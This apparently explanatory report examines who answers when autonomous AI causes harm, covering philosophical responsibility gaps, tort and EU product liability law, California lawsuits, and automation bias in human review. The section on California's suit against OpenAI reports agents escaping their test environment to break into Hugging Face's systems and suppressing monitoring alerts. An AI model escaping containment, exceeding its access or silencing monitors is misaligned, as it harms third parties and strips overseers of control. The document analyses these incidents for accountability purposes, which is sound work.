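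Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that the word "autonomous" helps organisations escape blame. Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step. Philosophers who follow Kant use it for a rational being's capacity to give itself moral law, which no current AI system has. When a company explains a failure by saying that its agent acted autonomously, listeners may take the word in the philosophical sense and stop asking about the people involved. In their example, an agent deletes a live software system, but people defined its permissions, designed its training process and authorised its deployment.

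This shows that human decisions always lie behind an agent's act. It doesn't show that any of them was wrong, and Medsker and Virmani themselves say that no individual fully controls how the agent's actions emerge. But it does draw attention to the decisions that are easiest to judge. For example, the office let its agent stop payments when it could have had the agent flag doubtful files for a caseworker. We can ask whether that was the right choice without knowing anything about the model.

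### Would a gap be a bad thing?

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that the technology creates a responsibility gap. As the philosopher John Danaher summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, if we can trace a harm to people, they are responsible for it. If we cannot, and the machine cannot appropriately be blamed, then it was a mistake to demand that somebody be responsible, so there is no gap. Tigard also suggests that some kinds of responsibility may be appropriate for some machines, because our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible.

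This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that every harm must have a culprit. It is less reassuring, because the harm may come from a system that replaced people we could have blamed. Königs claims more modestly that responsibility gaps may exist but need not worry us much. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The objection is mostly about the meaning of words, and Königs could hold the same view without using the word "gap".

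Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give more substantial reasons for concern. If designers, managers and regulators can all legitimately avoid blame, they have less incentive to make systems safe. Victims may be less likely to receive compensation, and they may not know whom to resent or may pick a scapegoat.

The worry about compensation is perhaps the easiest to answer. Königs distinguishes blame for damage from a moral duty to pay for it. The office could owe the claimant the missed rent even if everyone behaved well, just as a careful guest who breaks a vase may offer to replace it. Whether the law enforces such a duty is a separate question.

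Danaher goes further and argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some choices are tragic because every option violates a real obligation. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator will wrong one of them whatever she does. People may deceive themselves about such a choice, hand it to someone else, or make it and live with the guilt, and each of these has drawbacks. Handing the choice to a machine could have smaller drawbacks, since the machine would feel no guilt, but only if we don't then look for a person to blame.

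Danaher does not claim this holds for decisions in general, and it doesn't hold in the claimant's case. The claimant qualified under the rules, so paying would have wronged nobody. The argument might apply if the office had to choose which of two families got the only available flat. Even then, officials would have a motive to describe ordinary decisions as tragic ones, so somebody would have to check whether the choice was really tragic.

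### Four responsibility gaps

Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that "responsibility" covers several things, and that AI can open a gap in each of them. All four gaps could appear at the benefits office:

- There is a culpability gap if the payment stopped wrongly and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. The office tested the agent, the supplier passed on every warning it had, and the developer could not have foreseen the problem.
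- A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain their own conduct to one another. The claimant phones to ask why the money stopped, and the official who picks up the phone would like to help but has no reason to give.
- The public accountability gap concerns what public bodies owe to citizens. The office cannot explain the decision to a tribunal or to parliament, perhaps because the supplier keeps the workings secret. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of private contractors that could not or would not say why their welfare systems had failed in some US states.
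- An active responsibility gap can exist before anything has gone wrong. The people who build or run the agent may not realise that they have a duty to prevent wrongful stops, or they may lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it. The supplier's engineers might regard eligibility as the office's business, while the office's managers regard errors as the supplier's.

Some of these gaps can arise without machine learning. When software replaces caseworkers' judgement, discretion passes to the programmers who turn legislation into code and the analysts who manage the data. Outsiders rarely see their work. A simple program with fixed rules can therefore create a public accountability gap, even if any competent programmer could explain how the program works.

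Closing one gap may also leave another open. A minister can accept the blame and resign without telling the claimant why the payment stopped. A full explanation might satisfy the claimant but show that nobody was at fault.

The active responsibility gap differs from the others on the list because somebody is to blame. A manager who should have realised that preventing wrongful stops was part of the job has been negligent. The gap still deserves separate attention because the office can act on it before anyone loses money, for instance by giving a named official the job of looking for wrongful stops and the power to switch the agent off.

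### Too many people to blame

An apparent responsibility gap may be the problem of many hands that Bovens describes in organisations. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about this problem in 1980. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed it among four barriers to accountability in computing, along with the acceptance of bugs as inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and firms that own software without being liable for it.

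Nissenbaum's example was the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) recounts how a technician who typed commands too quickly could trigger a dose while the screen indicated that none had been delivered, so the technician would deliver another. The software was at fault, but the people behind it ranged from several programmers to company executives. The Therac-25 did not use machine learning, and there was plenty of human error.

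Königs sets the problem of many hands aside by imagining one engineer who designs, programs and operates the whole vehicle. One way to tell that problem from a true gap is to imagine, similarly, that one person had built, adapted and run the benefits agent, and knew everything that the developer, the supplier and the office knew between them. Perhaps the developer knew that the model sometimes confuses people who share a name, and the office knew that its files contain many shared names. A person who knew both facts would be negligent to let the agent stop payments, so this is a problem of many hands. If even this person would have had no reason to expect the error, the case is closer to a true gap.

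The test matters because the remedies differ. Better communication between the firms, or a rule that makes one of them answer for the whole, can address the problem of many hands, but neither would reveal a fault where there is none. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) draws a related distinction, proposing to replace the idea of a responsibility gap with two others, difficulty in identifying who is responsible and a mismatch in control.

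We can blame a company for sloppiness even if no single employee did anything terrible. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) includes among its possible responsibility gaps a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found that the company had been extremely sloppy. *Uncovering the gap* treats a similar choice as central to AI. Either the supposed gap comes down to the problem of many hands, or we must accept that a collective can be responsible. Holding the collective responsible seems reasonable for a benefits office, which has procedures, keeps records and can change how it works, though it may be less satisfying to a claimant who wants a particular person to apologise.

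### When the nearest person takes the blame

In practice, people often blame someone whether or not it is fair. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a human operator is blamed for a failure they had little control over. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 is one of Elish's main examples. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the critical water level, so the operators inferred from a related reading that there was plenty of water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident primarily to human error in a front-page headline. It later emerged that managers had ignored recurring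 trouble with the filters that set off the chain of events.

Thirty years later, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them made a basic error, pulling the nose up when he should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, and the stall warning misled them. It stopped when the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings as invalid, and sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the angle. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other planes.

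Elish sees the same pattern in the first reactions after one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Video showed the safety driver looking down shortly before the collision. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. In a preliminary report two months later, US accident investigators described how the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. Uber's system had also disabled Volvo's built-in safety features, which might have braked the car in time.

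The operators in all three cases did make mistakes, as Elish acknowledges for Three Mile Island and Flight 447. The complaint is that they took too large a share of the blame. This does not always happen. After the Therac-25 accidents, blame went to the computer and its manufacturer. Elish thinks this was partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry, and partly because the technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned. Operators are most likely to be blamed when an accident makes headlines at once and it seems they could have prevented it.

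Elish hand-picked these accidents and relies largely on press coverage, which shows whom reporters singled out but not how readers divided the blame among the operator, the machine and the company. An experiment could measure that by describing the same accident to different groups of people and varying only how much control the operator had.

As long as the benefits agent stops payments on its own, there is no operator to blame. If the office responds to complaints by making a junior caseworker approve 500 stops a day, people will be able to blame the caseworker, whose signature will be on every wrongful decision whether or not there was time to read the file.

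Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby offer a better way to give the claimant somebody to turn to. Writing about opaque AI in healthcare, they propose that the people involved voluntarily take some responsibility for harms for which they are not strictly to blame. The head of the benefits office could do this by apologising in person, restoring the payment and promising to find out how many other claimants the agent has cut off. This approach depends on the goodwill of people who could honestly say they did nothing wrong. The volunteer also needs authority over the agent, because a caseworker who takes responsibility cannot change how the office uses the agent.

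## Who answers in law when an autonomous system causes harm?

When an autonomous system harms someone, a court can make a firm pay whether or not anyone there feels responsible. The rules for this belong mostly to tort law, which decides when one party must compensate another for harm, and some of them apply even if everyone was careful. A system's autonomy rarely exempts a firm from these rules in principle. More often, it leaves the injured person unable to prove the case.

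### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose a driverless delivery van hits a cyclist. A supplier built the van's driving system on a developer's model, and a supermarket runs the van.

In a negligence claim, the cyclist must show that the defendant had a duty to take care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable injury. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and anyone can foresee that a driverless van might hit a cyclist. This weakens any argument by the supplier that nobody could have predicted that the van would mistake a cyclist in the rain for a reflection. The argument is stronger for a general-purpose agent, which may cause a kind of harm that nobody anticipated.

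It is often harder to show that the supplier was careless. The cyclist has to identify a precaution the supplier should have taken, but standards of care for AI are unsettled and most of the evidence is in the supplier's test records. Sometimes the circumstances are enough to suggest fault. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Anat Lior says that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without looking inside the system. If the van braked too late in heavy rain, however, the cyclist will probably need an expert and the supplier's data.

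A product liability claim concerns the product rather than the firm's conduct. The cyclist has to show that the van was defective and that the defect caused the injury. American courts distinguish manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its intended design, from design defects, where the design itself is unsafe. A trained model fits neither category well. Every copy is identical, so no single copy is the faulty one, and nobody designed the learned rule that failed. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would help claimants because they would not have to describe a better design for a network with billions of weights, but they would still need to find out what was in the data.

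Both kinds of claim require proof of causation, usually that the harm would probably not have happened otherwise. Suppose better training would have reduced collisions of this sort from four per million journeys to one. It would then have prevented three in four of them, and so probably this one. If it would only have reduced them from four to three, the cyclist loses, even though the poor training caused one in four of these collisions. Herbosch points out that courts already face this problem in medical malpractice cases, where nobody can be sure that proper treatment would have saved the patient, and concludes that tort law needs refinement for AI agents, not an overhaul. That seems right, at least about causation.

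Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. If a human driver had carelessly hit the cyclist, the supermarket would have to pay even if it had hired and trained the driver well. But this rule needs a wrongdoer, and software is not a legal person that can commit a wrong. To extend the rule, a court would have to decide what counts as careless driving by a van, and the answer might depend on whether it compared the van with a human driver or with other driverless vans. Agency law, which governs people who act on others' behalf, has a further difficulty. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes Christina Lee's argument that developers are "shadow principals", who keep influencing an agent after someone else has put it to work but fit none of the existing legal categories.

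The benefits claimant is in a worse position than the cyclist because the stopped payment caused only financial loss, for which negligence law gives limited redress. An appeal would recover the payment but perhaps not the cost of an eviction. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts compensate economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. Confusing two people with the same name probably wouldn't count as such behavior.

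### How the odds of proof affect precautions

When victims struggle to prove their case, firms also have less reason to prevent harm. Suppose a system will cause harm costing 100,000 unless the firm spends 30,000 on a precaution that prevents it. Society is 70,000 better off if the firm takes the precaution. But a firm that cares only about its own money will compare the 30,000 with its expected liability, which is the cost of the harm multiplied by the chance that victims can prove their case. If that chance is 20%, expected liability is 20,000 and the firm skips the precaution. The firm saves money by taking the precaution only if the chance is above 30%.

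The 20% may reflect more than one hurdle. If victims have a 50% chance of proving carelessness and then a 40% chance of proving causation, they win 20% of the time. If courts presumed causation and the firm could not rebut the presumption, victims would win 50% of the time. If courts instead dropped the carelessness requirement, victims would win 40% of the time. Either change would make the firm take the precaution.

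The example leaves out legal fees, insurance and reputation, any of which could change the result. It also assumes that the firm can pay damages. A start-up with assets of 25,000 would skip the precaution even if its victims always won in court, since it cannot lose more than that.

### Blaming the machine

A firm could try to avoid liability by saying the machine was responsible. Air Canada came close to doing this in a small claim in British Columbia. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt was researching flights after a grandmother's death when the airline's chatbot suggested applying for a bereavement fare retroactively. Air Canada's employees later said the airline didn't allow this. Moffatt asked for the difference in price, which Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability* puts at $880.

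Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". According to the Canadian law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently made a misleading statement through the chatbot, and that Moffatt relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

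These are findings, but the decision does not bind other courts, and the case was easy. Anyone could see the error by comparing the chatbot's plain words with the airline's policy, so nobody needed to know why the chatbot had made it.

California has ruled out a similar defence by statute. Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

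AB 316 is simple, but it may be less powerful than it sounds. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, late amendments clarified that a defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. In the cyclist's case, the supplier could no longer argue that the van acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the van's error, and a jury might not see much difference. It could also blame the developer or the supermarket. AB 316 doesn't make carelessness or causation easier to prove, so it improves a claimant's chances only where the forbidden defence would have worked. Judging by the tribunal's response to Air Canada, there were probably few such cases.

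### What the European Union changed

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), does more to address proof. Claimants must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between the two, but they do not have to show that anyone was careless. The directive expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules.

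A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. The maker of Matthias's self-teaching lift therefore couldn't escape liability merely by saying that the lift had learned its unsafe behaviour in the building.

The directive then helps claimants with the proof in several ways:

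- A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence that it holds. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.
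- Once there is a proven defect and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.
- If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions. The last matters most for opaque systems, because it applies even when the supplier has disclosed everything and nobody can explain the system. How much it helps claimants will depend on national courts. It may not help much where judges already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, because claimants must still show that a defect is "likely".

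The directive also covers cases where firms blame one another. In the cyclist's case, the supplier would be liable for the whole driving system and the developer for a defective model inside it. If both are liable, the cyclist can claim the full amount from either and leave the two firms to divide it between themselves. If the developer is outside the EU, its importer or representative can be liable too. The supermarket is not liable under the directive unless it built the system for its own use or substantially modified it, though it may still be liable for negligence under national law.

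The directive's most important limit is that it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover the benefits claimant's missed rent. Firms also have a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This resembles the responsibility gap that philosophers describe, but here it determines who bears the cost. Member states may remove the defence for particular categories of product if they can justify doing so.

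The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered some of what this leaves out. It would have applied to claims based on fault, including claims against organisations that use AI. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume a link between a defendant's fault and what its AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone with a purely financial loss or a discrimination complaint therefore still depends largely on each country's ordinary rules of proof.

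### Two undecided American cases

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a supplier must answer for discrimination in hiring decisions that its customers make with its software. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports that Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed part of their hiring to its software. At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides whether they would support a claim, so the ruling did not find that Workday had discriminated against anyone.

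In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants to join Mobley's age discrimination claim as a group. In June 2026, Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* reported that Workday must also face claims under California law. According to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*, the company's headquarters in the state gave those claims a sufficient basis.

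The dispute is now largely about whether applicants can sue together. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of 10 November 2026. In them, Workday asked the judge to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse wider classes that could include millions. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three features at issue, and that each customer switches them on and configures them.

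Few people could afford to sue alone over one rejected application, so the ruling on trying the cases together may decide whether most of them get a hearing. Workday may still be right that the cases differ too much for that. Members of the age group must also show that the software "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday says there is no evidence that it did, and applicants could not normally tell from a rejection email.

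California's suit against OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November 2026, is at an even earlier stage. It centres on the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI accepts that its agents got out of their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, so the dispute is mainly about whether OpenAI acted unlawfully. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

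California is suing under its unfair competition law and the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The suit is not a compensation claim by Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants orders to stop the alleged practices, restitution, the surrender of any profits from those practices, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. For a company of OpenAI's size, the orders could easily matter more than the penalties.

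OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That argument would not be a complete defense even in a negligence case. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them, because a whole industry can be slow to take a sensible precaution.

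### Should firms pay without proof of fault?

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its activity causes even if it took reasonable care, so it can owe compensation without deserving blame. Ramakrishnan cites Renee Henson, who would apply strict liability to catastrophic harm from AI models by classing the models as an abnormally dangerous activity. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that Florida's attorney general has pleaded both negligence and strict liability in a suit against OpenAI over harms allegedly connected with ChatGPT.

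Strict liability appeals to claimants because they need not establish what a careful AI firm would have done. It also affects how much a firm uses a system. A negligence court will ask whether a supermarket took care with its vans but is unlikely to ask whether it should have run fewer of them. Under strict liability, the supermarket pays for every collision, so it has a reason to consider both.

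Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence instead, partly because a firm does not collect all the benefits of a risky but useful product. Suppose a system brings 150,000 in benefits, of which the firm receives 60,000, and causes 100,000 of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Society makes a net gain of 50,000. A strictly liable firm would lose 40,000 by releasing the system, so it would keep it off the market. A careful firm under a negligence rule would release it, because it would not be liable for the harm. The weakness of this argument is that the victims would bear the 100,000 of harm and might get few of the benefits.

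Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove in some cases. If a model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of the safety people could legitimately expect, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This resembles the EU's presumption for obvious malfunctions. The EU's rules, in turn, make an allowance for defects that nobody could have discovered. The two approaches therefore differ less in practice than in name, and much depends on who has to explain a malfunction whose cause nobody understands.

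Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that US courts are unlikely under current law to impose strict liability on AI makers if judges see AI as socially useful. He thinks liability for negligence can still push firms towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

### When agents hire other agents

Both approaches work best when the claimant can identify whose system caused the harm. Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes a coordinating agent from company X that passes part of a job to company Y's agent, which then calls on company Z's agent. No person chose that combination. If the harm comes from how the three interact, each company may have taken reasonable care, which defeats a negligence claim. Each agent may also have worked as intended, so it is hard to say which product was defective.

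Srinivasan explains that the rules on component parts assume someone chose the parts in advance. It is uncertain whether company X has "assembled" a product when its agent picks the other two while running. The EU directive raises a similar problem, since a manufacturer is liable for a defective component only if the manufacturer fitted it or authorised or consented to its integration. One could argue that a firm that builds its agent to select freely consents to whatever the agent selects, but a court might well disagree.

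Srinivasan also criticises AB 316 for not specifying which of several companies loses the autonomy defence. On a natural reading, all of them do, because the statute covers anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. But it doesn't specify how they should divide the damages. Srinivasan suggests, among other things, presuming that the coordinating agent's developer is primarily responsible unless it can show otherwise. This would give the injured person someone to sue and give that developer a reason to be careful about which other agents its agent can call on. But a developer that was not at fault might be unable to rebut the presumption without records of what passed between the agents.

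### Would firms rather not know?

A more troubling objection is that liability may discourage firms from looking for risks. Ramakrishnan argues that developers have less reason to investigate and disclose poorly understood dangers if the results can be used against them in court. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying because society relies heavily on developers to discover those dangers.

This could happen with the earlier figures. A firm that knows little about its system has a 20% chance of losing and expects to pay 20,000. Suppose internal research would reveal the risk but also leave documents that raised the victims' chances to 50%. The firm would then spend 30,000 on the precaution to avoid an expected 50,000 in damages. Before counting the cost of the research, the firm would be 10,000 worse off for having done it, but society would be 70,000 better off.

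California's case against OpenAI could both discourage and encourage disclosure. Boone reports that Bonta cites the company's own disclosures, including its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise and its report that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. That gives other firms a reason to disclose less. But the state also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, while Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If a court penalises OpenAI for that gap, firms will also face a legal risk when they withhold incidents.

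Rules against concealment are less effective when a firm never does the research. The EU's disclosure duty covers only evidence the defendant has, so a firm that ran no tests has no results to hand over. But the firm can't rely on its own ignorance to show that a defect was undiscoverable, because that defence depends on the general state of knowledge, and a negligence court can treat the failure to test as carelessness. These two constraints help mainly where other people already know what the firm should have looked for, which is least likely with the newest models. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check that developers are investigating risks before anyone is hurt.

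## Does human review keep a person in charge?

Lawmakers often require a person to check an algorithm's decisions so that harmful ones can be caught before they take effect. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, proposals, guidance papers and other documents on such oversight in government. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does. Fourteen emphasise that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines the term.

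Lawmakers hope to get both consistency and flexibility by having officials review algorithmic decisions, since an algorithm applies the same rules to everybody and an official can make allowances for unusual circumstances. A named reviewer also gives a tribunal somebody to question. But human review protects people only if the reviewer can tell when the system is wrong.

### What Article 14 requires

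Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, firms must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
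- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

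The AI Act places most human oversight duties on the firm that supplies the system, but the organisation using it must assign competent people to the job. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that only the supplying firm has to make reviewers aware of automation bias, although working conditions also contribute to it. The benefits agent's supplier can put a warning on the screen, but the office decides how many files a caseworker gets. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. Proving that bias distorted a decision requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and this is often unknown.

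Article 14 does not apply yet. The law firm Cobalt reports that in July 2026 an amending regulation postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as education and asylum, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

### Before, during or after the decision

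*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the usual terms for a person's role in overseeing an AI system. Someone "in the loop" approves each decision. Someone "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong. Someone "over the loop" sets the system's aims and reviews its overall performance.

If a caseworker is in the loop at the benefits office, no payment stops until the caseworker agrees. In theory, this offers the most protection, but it takes the most time.

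A supervisor on the loop can halt the agent but has to notice the problem first, and a wrongly stopped payment looks the same on a dashboard as a rightly stopped one. Monitoring may not come naturally either. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), researchers asked participants to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests, and most participants set out to regrade every test themselves.

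Reviewing decisions after they are made is cheaper and can reveal patterns across many files, but it comes too late for a claimant who has already missed the rent. Many laws give people a right to human review only after a machine has decided. Green objects that this relies on people who have already been harmed to know about the right and use it.

### How often do people miss a machine's mistakes?

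Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem the system failed to flag. Recent experiments mostly measure the first error.

Training does not remove the bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. Some of that gap may come from losing good advice rather than being misled by bad advice, since no group worked without AI.

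In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in the same images twice, first alone and then with AI. They abandoned a correct estimate for wrong advice at a rate of about 7%, but the AI made them more accurate overall. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

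*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study that found a much bigger effect. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

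People can learn to distrust a bad adviser, but they need to find out when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss science, logic and probability questions with a language model. Those who learned the right answer after each conversation came to follow an always-wrong model 21% of the time, compared with 48% for those who didn't. A caseworker who wrongly approves a stop may never hear about the appeal, and so may be closer to the participants who got no feedback.

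How well people review AI output also depends on the effort required. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct any they flagged. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference, although *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that paying for accuracy made people rely on AI less and override it more.

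These experiments may exaggerate the problem for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs, and many of the other studies used online workers who had little reason to be careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) likewise measured a lower rate among cadets at West Point, the US military academy (3.9%), than among the general public (9.0%). But a caseworker with hundreds of files to clear in a day may have more in common with an online worker paid by the task than with a pathologist in a study.

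### Forty-eight seconds a file

Suppose the benefits agent recommends stopping 600 payments a day and one caseworker must approve each stop. In an eight-hour day without breaks, the caseworker has 48 seconds per file. If 2% of the recommendations are wrong, there are 12 errors a day, and a caseworker who catches a quarter of them misses nine. Those nine claimants lose their money, although a person reviewed and approved each decision.

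A catch rate of a quarter is plausible, though the real rate could be higher or lower. In the mammogram study, moderately experienced radiologists were right 24.8% of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

Catching three errors is worthwhile if the caseworker makes no new ones. But if the caseworker also wrongly reverses 1% of the 588 correct recommendations, or about six, the office makes 15 wrong decisions a day, three more than with no review. Six of those are payments to people who don't qualify, which is arguably less serious than cutting off someone who does. Still, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) is right to include the risks that reviewers introduce in its definition of effective oversight.

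More staff would help. Spending five minutes on each file would take 50 hours of work a day, which would require more than six caseworkers. Paying them might cancel the savings that led the office to buy the agent.

### Does review excuse bad systems?

Green argues that human review can be worse than useless. Green reads the evidence as showing that people mostly cannot judge when an algorithm is wrong, and often make the decision worse when they override it. A law that relies on their judgement therefore gives false reassurance, and agencies adopt systems that they would otherwise have had to fix or abandon.

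Green's best example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider the COMPAS risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court was worried about errors and bias in such scores but upheld the sentence, partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless if it can't change any sentence, and that it needs to be good enough to justify the changes if it does.

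Green also argues that review shifts blame from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it, a pattern Elish's "moral crumple zone" describes. Detroit police arrested a man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

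There is also good evidence that people can use an algorithm's advice and still exercise their own judgment. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 children in a US child protection agency, where teams of social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult an algorithm that scored each child's risk of being taken into foster care. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among those children, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply follow the score, and the benefits were mostly in the more complicated cases.

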